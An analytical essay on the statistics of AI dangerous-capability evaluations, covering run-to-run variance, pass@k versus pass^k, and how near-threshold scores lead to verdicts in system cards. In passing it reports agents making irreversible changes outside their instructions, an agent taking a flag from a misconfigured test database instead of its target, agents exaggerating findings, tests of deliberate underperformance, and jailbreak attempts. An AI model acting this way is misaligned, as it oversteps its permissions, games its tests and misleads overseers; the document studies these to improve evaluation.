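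*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) also separated variation between runs from the error due to a limited number of questions, using a test based on a detective board game. Models read clues in 11 cases and answered 37 questions, each graded from 0 to 3. Five complete runs each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 gave a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs. The limited number of questions contributed a standard error of 0.15. Variances add, so the total standard error for a single run is √(0.08² + 0.15²), or 0.17. Averaging five runs would reduce this only to about 0.15. The true uncertainty may be larger, because questions about the same case are related.

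DigiWorld is a more extreme example. It contains 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a named person, across 15 phone apps. D'Oro and colleagues ran each model 20 times in every configuration they sampled. The model failed all 20 runs in about 68% of configurations and succeeded in all 20 in about 32%, so repeating a configuration added almost no information.

To see how this affects error bars, they simulated tests with a known true score and computed 95% confidence intervals with the bootstrap, a resampling method that METR also uses. Intervals that accounted only for variation between runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Also accounting for the choice of configurations raised this to 56%, and adding the choice of scenarios raised it to 95%. An error bar based on 20 runs of the same tasks can therefore be narrow and still leave out most of the uncertainty.

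### What a single run can miss

Some safety questions are about whether a model ever does something, and for those a rare event can matter more than the average. Khurdi (2026) studied such events in *No Task Fails Every Time* by measuring damage instead of capability. Nine models worked on 20 customer-service and IT tasks in simulated company software. Khurdi counted a run as damaging if the model made an irreversible change outside its instructions, such as one that still needed a board's approval. A program detected these changes by comparing the database before and after the run. Every run started from a fresh copy of the same database, and most tasks had eight or 16 runs per model.

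No model caused damage on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the main analysis, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. For models that Khurdi had kept out of the study's development, the figure was 57.5%, but it comes from five combinations, fewer than the eight Khurdi had required in advance. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in five of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

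Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage on some runs and not others, so the study doesn't show how common such damage is in ordinary use. Evidence also suggests that run-to-run variation can be harmless for other purposes, such as ranking. Khurdi cites ClawsBench, another test of office agents, in which about half the variance in scores came from differences between runs. Its developers still found that rankings were stable with five runs per task.

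The same arithmetic applies to dangerous capabilities. If a model can complete a particular attack in one attempt out of six, an evaluator who tries once will usually see it fail. A test with many tasks is less vulnerable to this problem. A model with a 16% chance of completing each of 20 unrelated tasks has about a 97% chance of completing at least one if it tries each task once, although its score will probably be low.

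A single pass through a test can miss tasks that a model is able to solve. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long cyberattacks, with an average success rate of 59%. One pass would have shown about six successes on average.

### How many runs developers report

Readers of a system card need to know how many times a test was run to judge how much its result could change from one run to the next. OpenAI's card for Astra gives this number for some tests but omits it for others, including several that bear directly on thresholds.

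| Test in the Astra system card | Size | Runs per task stated in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests for the High level | 60 to 322 questions | None |
| Debugging of OpenAI's research experiments | 41 bugs | None |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 programs | None |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | 5, combining the progress made in all of them |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs | 4 for the best-of-four score |
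| Deliberate underperformance on hazardous-knowledge questions | 400 questions | 3 |

Sometimes the scores give a clue to the number of runs, as they did for TroubleshootingBench. The virology test has 322 questions and gives no partial credit, so a single complete run could not produce Astra's scores of 55.78% and, with refusals counted as correct, 63.11%. Producing both would take at least five complete runs. Astra's 78.05% on the debugging test equals 32 bugs out of 41, which is consistent with a single run. If half of the variance on that test came from within tasks, the standard deviation between single runs would be about 4.6 points, or two bugs. That could matter because OpenAI cites this score as below its cutoff for High capability in AI self-improvement.

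Stating the type of error bar doesn't fully solve the problem either. For the test of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI says that its error bars are 95% Wilson intervals and that it took three answers per question, but not whether it counted those answers as separate observations. If it did, and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, 1,200 answers would give only about as much information as 600 independent ones, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.4.

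Small outside evaluations have a different problem, which is that they cover few kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model remains far from replacing the company's researchers, and adds that external testing supported this conclusion. METR (2026) based part of its assessment of the model on five tasks, which it ran during ten business days of access. One of the five consisted of many arguments to judge, so METR may have collected a lot of data. But even unlimited runs of five kinds of work would reveal little about how the model does on a sixth. METR called its evaluation preliminary and said that it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

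### One browser and one operating system

OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra covered one browser and one operating system, a sample so small that it is almost useless for estimating how often Astra succeeds. When a model succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

However, one success can be enough to show that the capability exists. A weak model may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is extremely unlikely to produce a working attack on a hardened browser by luck, since that takes a long series of correct steps. Evaluators still need to check that the success was genuine, as OpenAI's experts did when they noticed the missing protections in the first browser build.

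OpenAI would have learned much less from a single failure. Astra needed 29 hours for its first success against the browser, so a 24-hour test would have recorded a failure. Bad luck could also have produced one. If Astra succeeded in one attempt out of five, a single attempt would fail 80% of the time. A single failed attempt is compatible with any success rate up to 97.5%, although repeated failures would lower that limit.

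For this reason, OpenAI's result doesn't contradict Irregular's, which included no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The test conditions also differed. Irregular gave Astra no access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave it web access and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents at once.

Irregular's failures matter for whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, as the Critical definition requires. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" of these long tests, but it describes only the two successes and doesn't say how many attempts failed. If ten other attempts had failed, the two successes would still prove that Astra can break into a hardened system, but the failures would make it much less likely that Astra can break into most of these systems.

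## Should a model be judged on one attempt or on many?

Suppose a model attacks the same system five times and succeeds once. An evaluator could report a success rate of 20%, count the system as broken, or conclude that the model can't do the job reliably. Each of these descriptions is accurate, and each corresponds to a standard measure:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks.
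- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it to measure reliability.

If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Both change quickly as k grows.

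| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one in 100 | All 10 succeed | All 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 60% | 0.6% |

Someone who can try a task 100 times will almost certainly get at least one success from a model that succeeds 5% of the time, and at least one failure from a model that succeeds 95% of the time.

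### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, noted that this can give very noisy results. They credited the measure itself to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, and added a better way to estimate it. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and calculates

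1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k failed attempts. The formula gives the share of sets of k attempts that contain a success. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 21 of those contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over tasks. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

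The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives both formulas and notes that they assume interchangeable attempts. The assumption fails if an early attempt changes something that later ones depend on, for example by locking an account.

Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives estimates of pass@k that are too low on average. Take a task with a true success rate of 5%, for which pass@10 is 40%. In ten attempts, the evaluator will see no successes 60% of the time and estimate zero. Averaged over all possible results, this shortcut gives 28%. The unbiased formula averages 40%, although with only ten attempts its estimate for any one task is either 0% or 100%. Five attempts are too few for either method to reliably estimate what would happen in 100.

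### Why an average success rate can't be converted

A more serious error is to estimate the success rate over many attempts from the average single-attempt rate across a whole test. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, it solved 70.2%, whereas it would have solved practically all of them if every problem had a 28.8% chance of being solved on each attempt.

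Because problems differ in difficulty, a model's average success rate can overstate how much repeated attempts help. Three of the paper's example problems had success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, which average 36%. Ten attempts at a problem with a 36% success rate would almost always include a success. Ten attempts at each of these three problems would produce at least one success nearly 100%, 84% and 5% of the time, for an average of 63%. Extra attempts add little on a problem the model usually solves, and ten are too few to help much on one it solves once in 200 tries.

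At the extreme, a model with a pass@1 of 5% might always solve one task in 20 and never solve the others. Its pass@100 would still be 5%, compared with 99.4% for a model that had a 5% chance on every task. Estimating from the average pass@1, as if all tasks were equally hard, therefore gives an upper bound for pass@k and a lower bound for pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the τ-bench result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in one attempt. If the tasks had all been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of them, but the actual figure was 25%.

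SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test with 262 programs, shows the same effect in current models. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for one attempt and for four.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 if all tasks were equally hard | Reported pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.98% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |

Sol failed all four attempts on 82 programs. If both of its scores come from the same attempts, it succeeded about 81% of the time on the other 180. So Sol's attempts at a given program usually had the same result, and three more tries made little difference.

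Vals AI's *SRE Bench*, a leaderboard page with separate runs of the test, shows that difficulty varies widely by type of program. In those runs, Sol fully solved 66% of the network protocol programs but none of the games, where it completed an average of 3.5 of the six objectives per program. An attempt counts as a success only if the model completes all six, so pass@1 on SRE-Bench is already a strict measure.

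For pass@4, OpenAI must have counted a program as solved if any of the four attempts solved it. Its description, "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", could also mean the best of four complete passes through the test. But if passes averaged 88%, their standard deviation would be at most two points, so a score of 99.2% on one pass would be extremely unlikely.

### What "solved" means on two other cyber tests

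Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* puts Sol's at 27%. The averages are easier to interpret, because the number of scenarios solved at least once can only grow with more attempts, and neither Irregular nor OpenAI says how many attempts there were.

Astra's two figures are also consistent with very different levels of reliability. If its success rate was about the same on all nine scenarios, its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen scenario would be only 11%. If it almost always succeeded on some scenarios and rarely on others, that chance could be as high as 56%.

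*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) pools attempts more generously. It divides the construction of an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code, and a program checks each step. The main score gives a model credit for every step it completed in any of three attempts, because Lee and Brumley wanted to know the most a model could do within a fixed budget. OpenAI used five attempts. If the model runs its own code in any of them, it scores 16 out of 16 for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the number of different steps it completed across all five.

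This is more lenient than pass@5. A model that completed three steps in one attempt and three different ones in another would get credit for six. Pooling doesn't inflate the score for a flaw that the model fully exploits in one attempt, but it does hide how often the model succeeds. Astra could have earned its perfect score by fully exploiting each flaw in only one attempt out of five. Its success rate was probably much higher, since it also scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

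Lee and Brumley report some of this missing information. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in their study, fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws. Its median success rate on those 18 was two out of three attempts.

### An attacker who can keep trying

pass@k fits an attacker who can repeat an attempt cheaply and can tell when one has worked. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* makes this case using ten websites with flaws modeled on real incidents. The models, which date from 2025, solved nine of them. On three of the nine they succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs, but a run cost about $2, and four or five runs were unlikely to alert anyone. Wiz Research and Irregular therefore counted these sites as solved. Five runs would succeed at least once 83% of the time at the lower rate and 99% at the higher.

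They also reported the cost per success, including failed runs. For a single task, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, so a $2 run that works 30% of the time costs about $7 per success. The person who first found one of the three flaws received a $27,500 bounty.

Harder targets cost more to attack. Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, or about $25,000 for three attempts at each of the 41 flaws. If it succeeded in two out of three attempts on each of the 18 flaws it exploited, each working exploit cost roughly $700, including failed attempts. The first researcher to submit a working exploit for one of these flaws earns a $10,000 bounty, so failing a third of the time matters very little to an attacker.

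Token use can also be a better basis for comparison than the number of attempts. On SRE-Bench, Astra's four attempts together used about as many output tokens as one attempt by Sol. A comparison at equal token use is therefore closer to 99.2% for Astra with four attempts against 55.9% for Sol with one.

These figures assume that recognizing success is free. In the Wiz study, each site contained a hidden flag that proved the attack had worked. Without such a signal, the agents tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings, and somebody would have to check their claims. If an attempt costs a, produces a claim that needs checking with probability q, and each check costs v, then

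cost per real success = (a + qv) / p

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and really succeeds 5% of the time. If checking is free, each success costs $40 on average. If half of all attempts produce a plausible claim of success and an expert charges $100 to check each claim, each success costs $1,040 on average.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, most of the benefit of making 100 attempts at a problem came from having a way to check them. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. When it made 100 attempts at each problem and automatic tests picked out a correct program, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead submitted the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

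In cybersecurity, it is often easy to check whether an attempt worked, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. If a novice troubleshooting a biological procedure gets ten different answers from a model, the correct one may be among them, but finding it could take ten rounds of laboratory work. Unless the novice has some other way to rule out bad answers, pass@1 is a better guide to how much the model helps them.

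### An attacker who gets one try

pass@1 also fits an attack on a live system whose defenders would notice a failure and shut the attacker out. Many real cases fall between one try and unlimited tries. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is then

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

An attacker who succeeds on 5% of attempts and can keep trying until caught has a 100% chance of eventually succeeding if defenders never notice failures, and a 5% chance if they always do. If defenders catch one failure in five, the chance is 21%, and an evaluator who reported pass@100 would badly overestimate the threat.

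However, an attacker who can obtain a copy of the target software isn't limited to one try. They can fail in private as often as they like and wait to use the exploit until it works. OpenAI's browser and operating system tests were similar, since Astra had the source code and builds of its targets. In such cases, only the finished exploit has to be reliable. Lee and Brumley's grading reflects this. A model may fail in two of its three attempts at building an exploit, but the exploit counts only if it works in three consecutive rounds with different random memory layouts.

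### A model working without supervision

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a model that finds and exploits flaws "without human intervention", but it doesn't require the model to succeed on the first try. If an unsupervised agent can test its own exploits and start again after a failure, pass@k is as appropriate for it as for a patient human attacker.

pass^k matters more when nobody, including the model, would notice a mistake. An agent running a company's research might make an error in one experiment that spoils every later one. The gap between occasional and consistent success can be large even for recent models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right at least once in three attempts on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, but did so all three times on only 31%. A developer that wants to know whether its model could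 replace researchers should care about the lower number.

The same measure applies to safeguards. In OpenAI's test of multi-turn jailbreaks (conversations designed to get around a model's refusals), an automated attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The defender's pass^n and the attacker's pass@n add up to 100%. If a safeguard holds 99% of the time on a given request, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts.

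### Reporting the highest score

Developers often report the highest score across something other than repeated attempts. Each score in OpenAI's announcement is the highest at any level of reasoning effort, and on some biology tests OpenAI reports the higher score of two versions of Astra. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores pushes the result upward, because that score is usually one that chance has raised.

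This effect is larger when scores are noisier. If five settings are equally good and their scores vary independently, the best score will be about 1.16 standard deviations too high on average. For the programming agents discussed earlier, the typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which would make the best of five about 1.7 points too high. With 50 similar tasks, it would be about 5.5 points too high. If the settings do differ in quality, part of the gain is real, but the best score still tends to be somewhat too high.

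Taking the maximum can be a sensible precaution, because an attacker will look for the setting that works best, and averaging over bad settings would understate the danger. It also makes a low result more convincing, since luck in choosing among ten scores can't explain why even the best one is below the cutoff. A maximum above the cutoff is weaker evidence, because picking the highest score biases the estimate upward. The developer can remove that bias by running the winning setting again and using only the new runs to estimate its score. Or it can accept the risk of a false alarm, which may be reasonable if the added safeguards impose little burden.

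Taking a model's best result from many attempts also makes the score more vulnerable to errors in the test. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a model that can't do a task has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 100 tries. More attempts also give a model more chances to find a loophole. During the Wiz study, one agent gave up on its target website, found a misconfigured database in the test system and took the flag from there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly notes that when a jailbreak attacker has a large budget, both the model and the grader have to hold up every time. Someone should therefore inspect any success that decides a verdict, especially if it happened only once in many attempts.

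Lee and Brumley avoided some of these problems by treating one setup as primary and reporting the others separately. GPT-5.5 never managed to run its own code in the primary setup or in one that gave it reminders partway through. With OpenAI's own Codex software, it succeeded on one flaw out of 41. That success shows the model could do it, but reporting only the best setup would have hidden how rare success was.

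### Why one cutoff can't serve different measures

Suppose a developer had set a cutoff of 60% on SRE-Bench. Sol would be below it with one attempt per program and above it with four. Both results would be correct, so the cutoff would be meaningless unless the developer specified how many attempts it allowed.

Changing k can reverse the ranking of two models. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k. A model with a 20% chance on every task has a pass@1 of 20% but a pass@10 of 89%. The first model is more dangerous if an attacker has one try, and the second is more dangerous if the attacker has ten.

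Cutoffs based on human performance raise the same issue. If experts answered each question once, their scores are comparable to a model's pass@1. Comparing them with the model's best of five would give the model four extra attempts per question.

Lee and Brumley kept the number of attempts, k, equal across models. They had five attempts per flaw for Anthropic's models and three for other developers' models, so they left two of the five out of the main comparison. Between the system cards for Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard more closely. It says that this and a change in its test software slightly raised scores. A cutoff carried over from the earlier card would therefore have become slightly easier to cross.

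Scores at the same k are still not comparable if the attempts differ. ExploitBench lets a model submit any number of trial exploits within one attempt, up to a limit of 300 turns, each made up of some reasoning and one action. On OpenAI's newer version of the test, with 20 recent flaws, Sol scored 5.5% under that limit and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. With a cutoff of 10%, the turn limit alone would have determined whether Sol crossed it.

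## What happens when a score lies close to the cutoff?

The exact score hardly matters when a model is far above or below a cutoff. When the score is close, the verdict can depend on whether the model got lucky on a single task, whether the developer set the cutoff at 80% or 75%, and how the developer handles inconclusive results.

### Where cutoffs come from

OpenAI bases its cutoffs for most of the tests relevant to High capability in biology on the scores of human experts. On the virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. Their 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile. The cutoffs for ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench are also 80th percentiles, from groups of 19 and 12 scientists respectively. For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI used a consensus score, based on the most common expert answer to each question.

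The reasoning is presumably that a novice whose model troubleshoots as well as a strong expert has something like that expert on call. But this doesn't explain why the cutoff should be the 80th percentile, since advice from a median expert might also get a novice past a failed step. The choice made no difference on the virology test, where GPT-6 Astra scored far above the cutoff. It may have mattered on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the only one of the four tests on which Astra fell short of the cutoff, because its score there could still be above the median.

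These cutoffs, like the model's score, contain sampling error because they are estimated from small groups. If OpenAI picks 12 scientists at random, there is a 7% chance that none of them reaches the true 80th percentile of their profession, which would make the cutoff too low. There is also a 7% chance that five or more exceed it, which would make the cutoff too high.

Another approach is to compare the model with existing tools. OpenAI set the cutoff for one DNA design test, which it has now retired, at winning 90% of comparisons with a free design program. It reasoned that the program is simple and widely available, so only a very high win rate would suggest a new kind of capability. Astra won 11.27% of its comparisons.

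The hardest cutoffs to set were for three new tests of Critical capability, which ask a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments. OpenAI wrote that setting each cutoff "is difficult" and chose preliminary numbers after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the mutation test, it also used a baseline from earlier experimental data.

| What the model predicts | Cutoff | Astra's best score |
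|---|---|---|
| Effects of small changes to a protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How readily certain viruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Chance is unlikely to explain these shortfalls. OpenAI tested two versions of Astra, and their scores differed by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.55, while the gaps to the cutoffs were 0.20, 0.30 and 3.18. The bigger uncertainty is whether the cutoffs are in the right place. On the protein test, 0.60 means the model's predictions account for roughly 60% of the variation in the measurements. Nobody knows whether an expert designing a dangerous pathogen would need 60%, 40% or 90%. A survey can collect informed guesses, but if the 14 experts' answers ranged from 0.35 to 0.85, Astra's score would already be higher than some of them.

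Astra came closest on an older test for the Critical level, which involves engineered viral shells. It scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529. If the 1,100 predictions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's score is about 0.48 to 0.57, so even this score is below the cutoff by more than sampling error.

### Thirty-two bugs out of 41

The verdict on Astra was closer for AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78% on the debugging test, one of five tests in that area, which corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. Each bug had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI called the score a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but described it as "still being below our indicative threshold for High capability".

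OpenAI doesn't give a numerical cutoff in its discussion of the result. Since a model that fixed 33 bugs would score 80.49%, Astra could have missed the cutoff by a single bug. The 95% Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 63% to 88%, so any cutoff up to 88% would fall inside it. The table shows what three possible cutoffs would imply.

| Possible cutoff | Bugs a model must fix | Astra's shortfall | Chance that a model with a true rate 5 points above the cutoff scores below it | Chance that Astra's true rate is above the cutoff |
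|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 | 1 bug | 15% | 32% |
| 85% | 35 | 3 bugs | 11% | 9% |
| 90% | 37 | 5 bugs | 5% | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that every true rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the test. Someone who already expected Astra to be strong would put the chances higher.

Astra's true rate is almost certainly below a cutoff of 90%, but the test gives very little evidence about which side of an 80% cutoff it is on. This is because a model with a true rate of exactly 80% would fix fewer than 33 bugs 44% of the time.

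The single score also combines ordinary bug fixes with six tasks that ask the model to rediscover misaligned behavior or faulty training environments from real experiments, without telling it what to look for. The score fits a total of 41 tasks, which appears to include these six. Astra would then have fixed 26 of the 35 ordinary bugs (74%) if it solved all six of these tasks, or 32 (91%) if it solved none.

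OpenAI defends the verdict by saying that Astra still solves "only a subset" of difficult debugging tasks. That isn't very convincing, since a model that fixed 40 of the 41 bugs would also have solved only a subset. To reach the High threshold, a model must help as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer, and such an engineer probably wouldn't fix all 41 either. OpenAI's researchers did eventually fix them all, but only because the test consists of bugs with known solutions. To find out what score matches a good engineer, OpenAI would have to give the same bugs, with a time limit, to engineers who had never seen them.

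A stronger defense of the verdict is that debugging is only one part of research. Astra could be as good as a mid-career engineer at finding bugs and still be much worse at designing experiments. That weakness would justify the verdict even if the debugging score had been above the cutoff, but then the cutoff would have played little part in the decision.

### A High verdict eleven weeks later

OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. According to their system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is High in AI self-improvement. It is the first model with that rating OpenAI has released publicly. Mowshowitz expected the result and gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging".

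Two models can get different verdicts even if they differ little in ability. Suppose both took the 41-bug test, with a cutoff of 80%, and both had a true rate of exactly 80%. One would pass and the other would fail 49% of the time if their results were independent, and less often if they tended to fix the same bugs.

The 41-bug test would give good evidence of a real difference if one model fixed several bugs that the other couldn't. If GPT-6.2 Astra fixed six bugs that GPT-6.2 Sol missed, and Sol fixed none that Astra missed, equally able models would produce a split that uneven only 3% of the time. The figure is 6% for a split of five to zero and 11% for a split of eight to two. A gap of two or three bugs would be almost no evidence of a real difference, even if the cutoff fell between the two scores. OpenAI would then need other evidence to justify treating the models differently, such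 as several tests that all favored the same model or reports from researchers who had used both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess High self-improvement separately from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which tests a verdict depends on. The biology and cybersecurity chapters make the same distinction. Readers of the earlier card had to guess how much each of the five self-improvement tests counted.

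The short time between the two Astra models is another reason to take a near miss seriously. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be below High on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra to have reached it by November 17. This doesn't show that the first judgment was wrong, since GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest, they grow by about 60% in eleven weeks, so a model just below a cutoff is likely to have a successor above it soon.

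### Three rules for a close result

Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when its true success rate on tasks like these 41 bugs reaches 80%. This is the level of concern. The developer can turn a score into a decision in several ways:

- **Point score.** Treat the model as having crossed if it scores at least 80%. That takes 33 bugs.
- **Upper end.** Treat the model as having crossed if the upper end of its 95% Wilson interval is at least 80%. That takes 28 bugs.
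- **Buffer.** Set the cutoff below the level of concern, for example at 70%, and compare the score with that. That takes 29 bugs.

The table shows how often each rule would sound the alarm for models with different true rates.

| Model's true rate | Point score | Upper end | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% | 18% | 11% |
| 70% | 9% | 67% | 54% |
| 80% (level of concern) | 56% | 98% | 95% |
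| 85% | 85% | 99.8% | 99% |

The point-score rule rarely flags a model well below the level of concern, but it misses 44% of models exactly at that level and 15% of models five points above it. The upper-end rule misses almost none of them, but it flags two-thirds of models with a true rate of 70%, which the developer considers safe. The buffer rule has almost the same error rates as the upper-end rule on a test of this size.

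The two cautious rules behave very differently on a larger test. With 400 tasks, the upper-end rule would trigger the alarm only at a score of about 76% or higher, so a model with a true rate of 70% would trigger it less than 1% of the time. Under the buffer rule, the same model would still trigger it about half the time, because the buffer doesn't shrink as the test becomes more precise. A fixed buffer makes sense if the developer is worried about things that more tasks can't fix, such as users finding better ways to prompt the model or a new version arriving before the next round of tests. Google's alert thresholds have this purpose.

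Under the upper-end rule, a developer with a small test can reduce false alarms by adding tasks, which is a good incentive. Waiting for statistically significant evidence of danger, meaning that the lower end of the interval had to reach 80%, would instead reward small tests. A model would have to fix 38 of the 41 bugs to trigger the alarm, and one with a true rate of 90% would fall short 60% of the time. A developer could avoid alarms entirely by using only ten tasks, because the Wilson interval for a perfect score would start at 72% and no result could trigger the stronger safeguards.

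OpenAI's wording suggests that it compared Astra's point score with the cutoff. Under the upper-end rule, Astra would have counted as above any cutoff up to 88%. However, OpenAI may have already built a buffer into the cutoff, since it calls the number "indicative" and doesn't equate it with the capability threshold. A point score of 78% would be fairly reassuring if the cutoff was 85% and the true level of ability that worried OpenAI was 95%, but not if both were 80%. Publishing a cutoff is therefore much more useful if the developer also says what true level of ability it is worried about.

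Which rule is best depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed crossing, the developer minimizes its expected cost by treating the model as having crossed whenever

chance that the model has crossed > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when the chance of a crossing is above 10%. By the estimates above, the developer should act on Astra's result if the level of concern were 80%, where the chance is 32%, but not if it were 85%, where the chance is 9%. Nobody can measure precisely how bad each error is. But the point-score rule is about right only if the two are equally bad, and a delayed release seems unlikely to be as bad as the severe harms that the thresholds describe.

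False alarms still matter, especially if they happen often. Developers that repeatedly impose expensive safeguards on harmless models may come to ignore the tests or set the next cutoff higher. With only ten tasks, an upper-end rule would flag so many models that it would barely separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

A developer also has to decide what to do when a new model scores slightly lower than the last one. If four successive models all had true rates exactly at the cutoff, and each had an even chance of passing, they would not all get the same verdict seven times out of eight. Turning safeguards on and off in response would be pointless. Mowshowitz reports that scores on the tests for High biological capability fell slightly with GPT-6.2, and OpenAI kept the High designation. That is sensible, because a small drop is weak evidence that a model has lost a capability its predecessor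 had.

### Do developers explain how scores lead to verdicts?

In 2025, a critic argued that reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support the companies' claims about safety. The main complaint was that the companies published scores and announced a verdict without explaining how the scores led to it. They also usually didn't say what result would have changed the verdict.

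In its report on o3, a model released in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have met its High threshold. It described four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI considered one nearly saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the High threshold, but it didn't explain what o3 still lacked or what score would have shown that it had crossed.

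The phrase "on the cusp" reasonably describes a close result, but it doesn't specify what the developer should do about it. Under a buffer rule, a model on the cusp would set off the alarm, because the buffer exists to catch such models. OpenAI instead treated a close score as below the cutoff. That might have been right if the tests covered only some of the skills a novice needs, but OpenAI would have had to say which skills were missing and how it knew.

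The other companies had similar problems. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people through the main obstacles to making a weapon, but the scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human results for comparison. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said one set of biology questions was saturated and could no longer be used to rule out a dangerous capability. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it said those models scored below the cutoff on the same questions and didn't mention its earlier doubts.

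OpenAI has answered part of this criticism in its recent reports. Anyone can now look up the four cutoffs for High biological capability, see how OpenAI chose them, and check that Astra passed three. OpenAI has also published the cutoffs for the Critical level and acknowledges that they are preliminary. Critics can argue that 0.60 is too high, which they couldn't do if OpenAI had only said that Astra did poorly.

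Publishing a cutoff doesn't show why a score above it indicates danger or how the test results are combined. o3 matched or beat experts on three tests and was rated below High, while GPT-6 Astra passed expert-based cutoffs on three tests and was rated High. The tests and human baselines weren't identical for the two models, so both ratings may have been right, but a reader who knew only how many tests each model had passed couldn't have predicted them. The GPT-6 Astra card gives less explanation for self-improvement. Its text compares only one of the five test results with a cutoff and doesn't state the cutoff's value.

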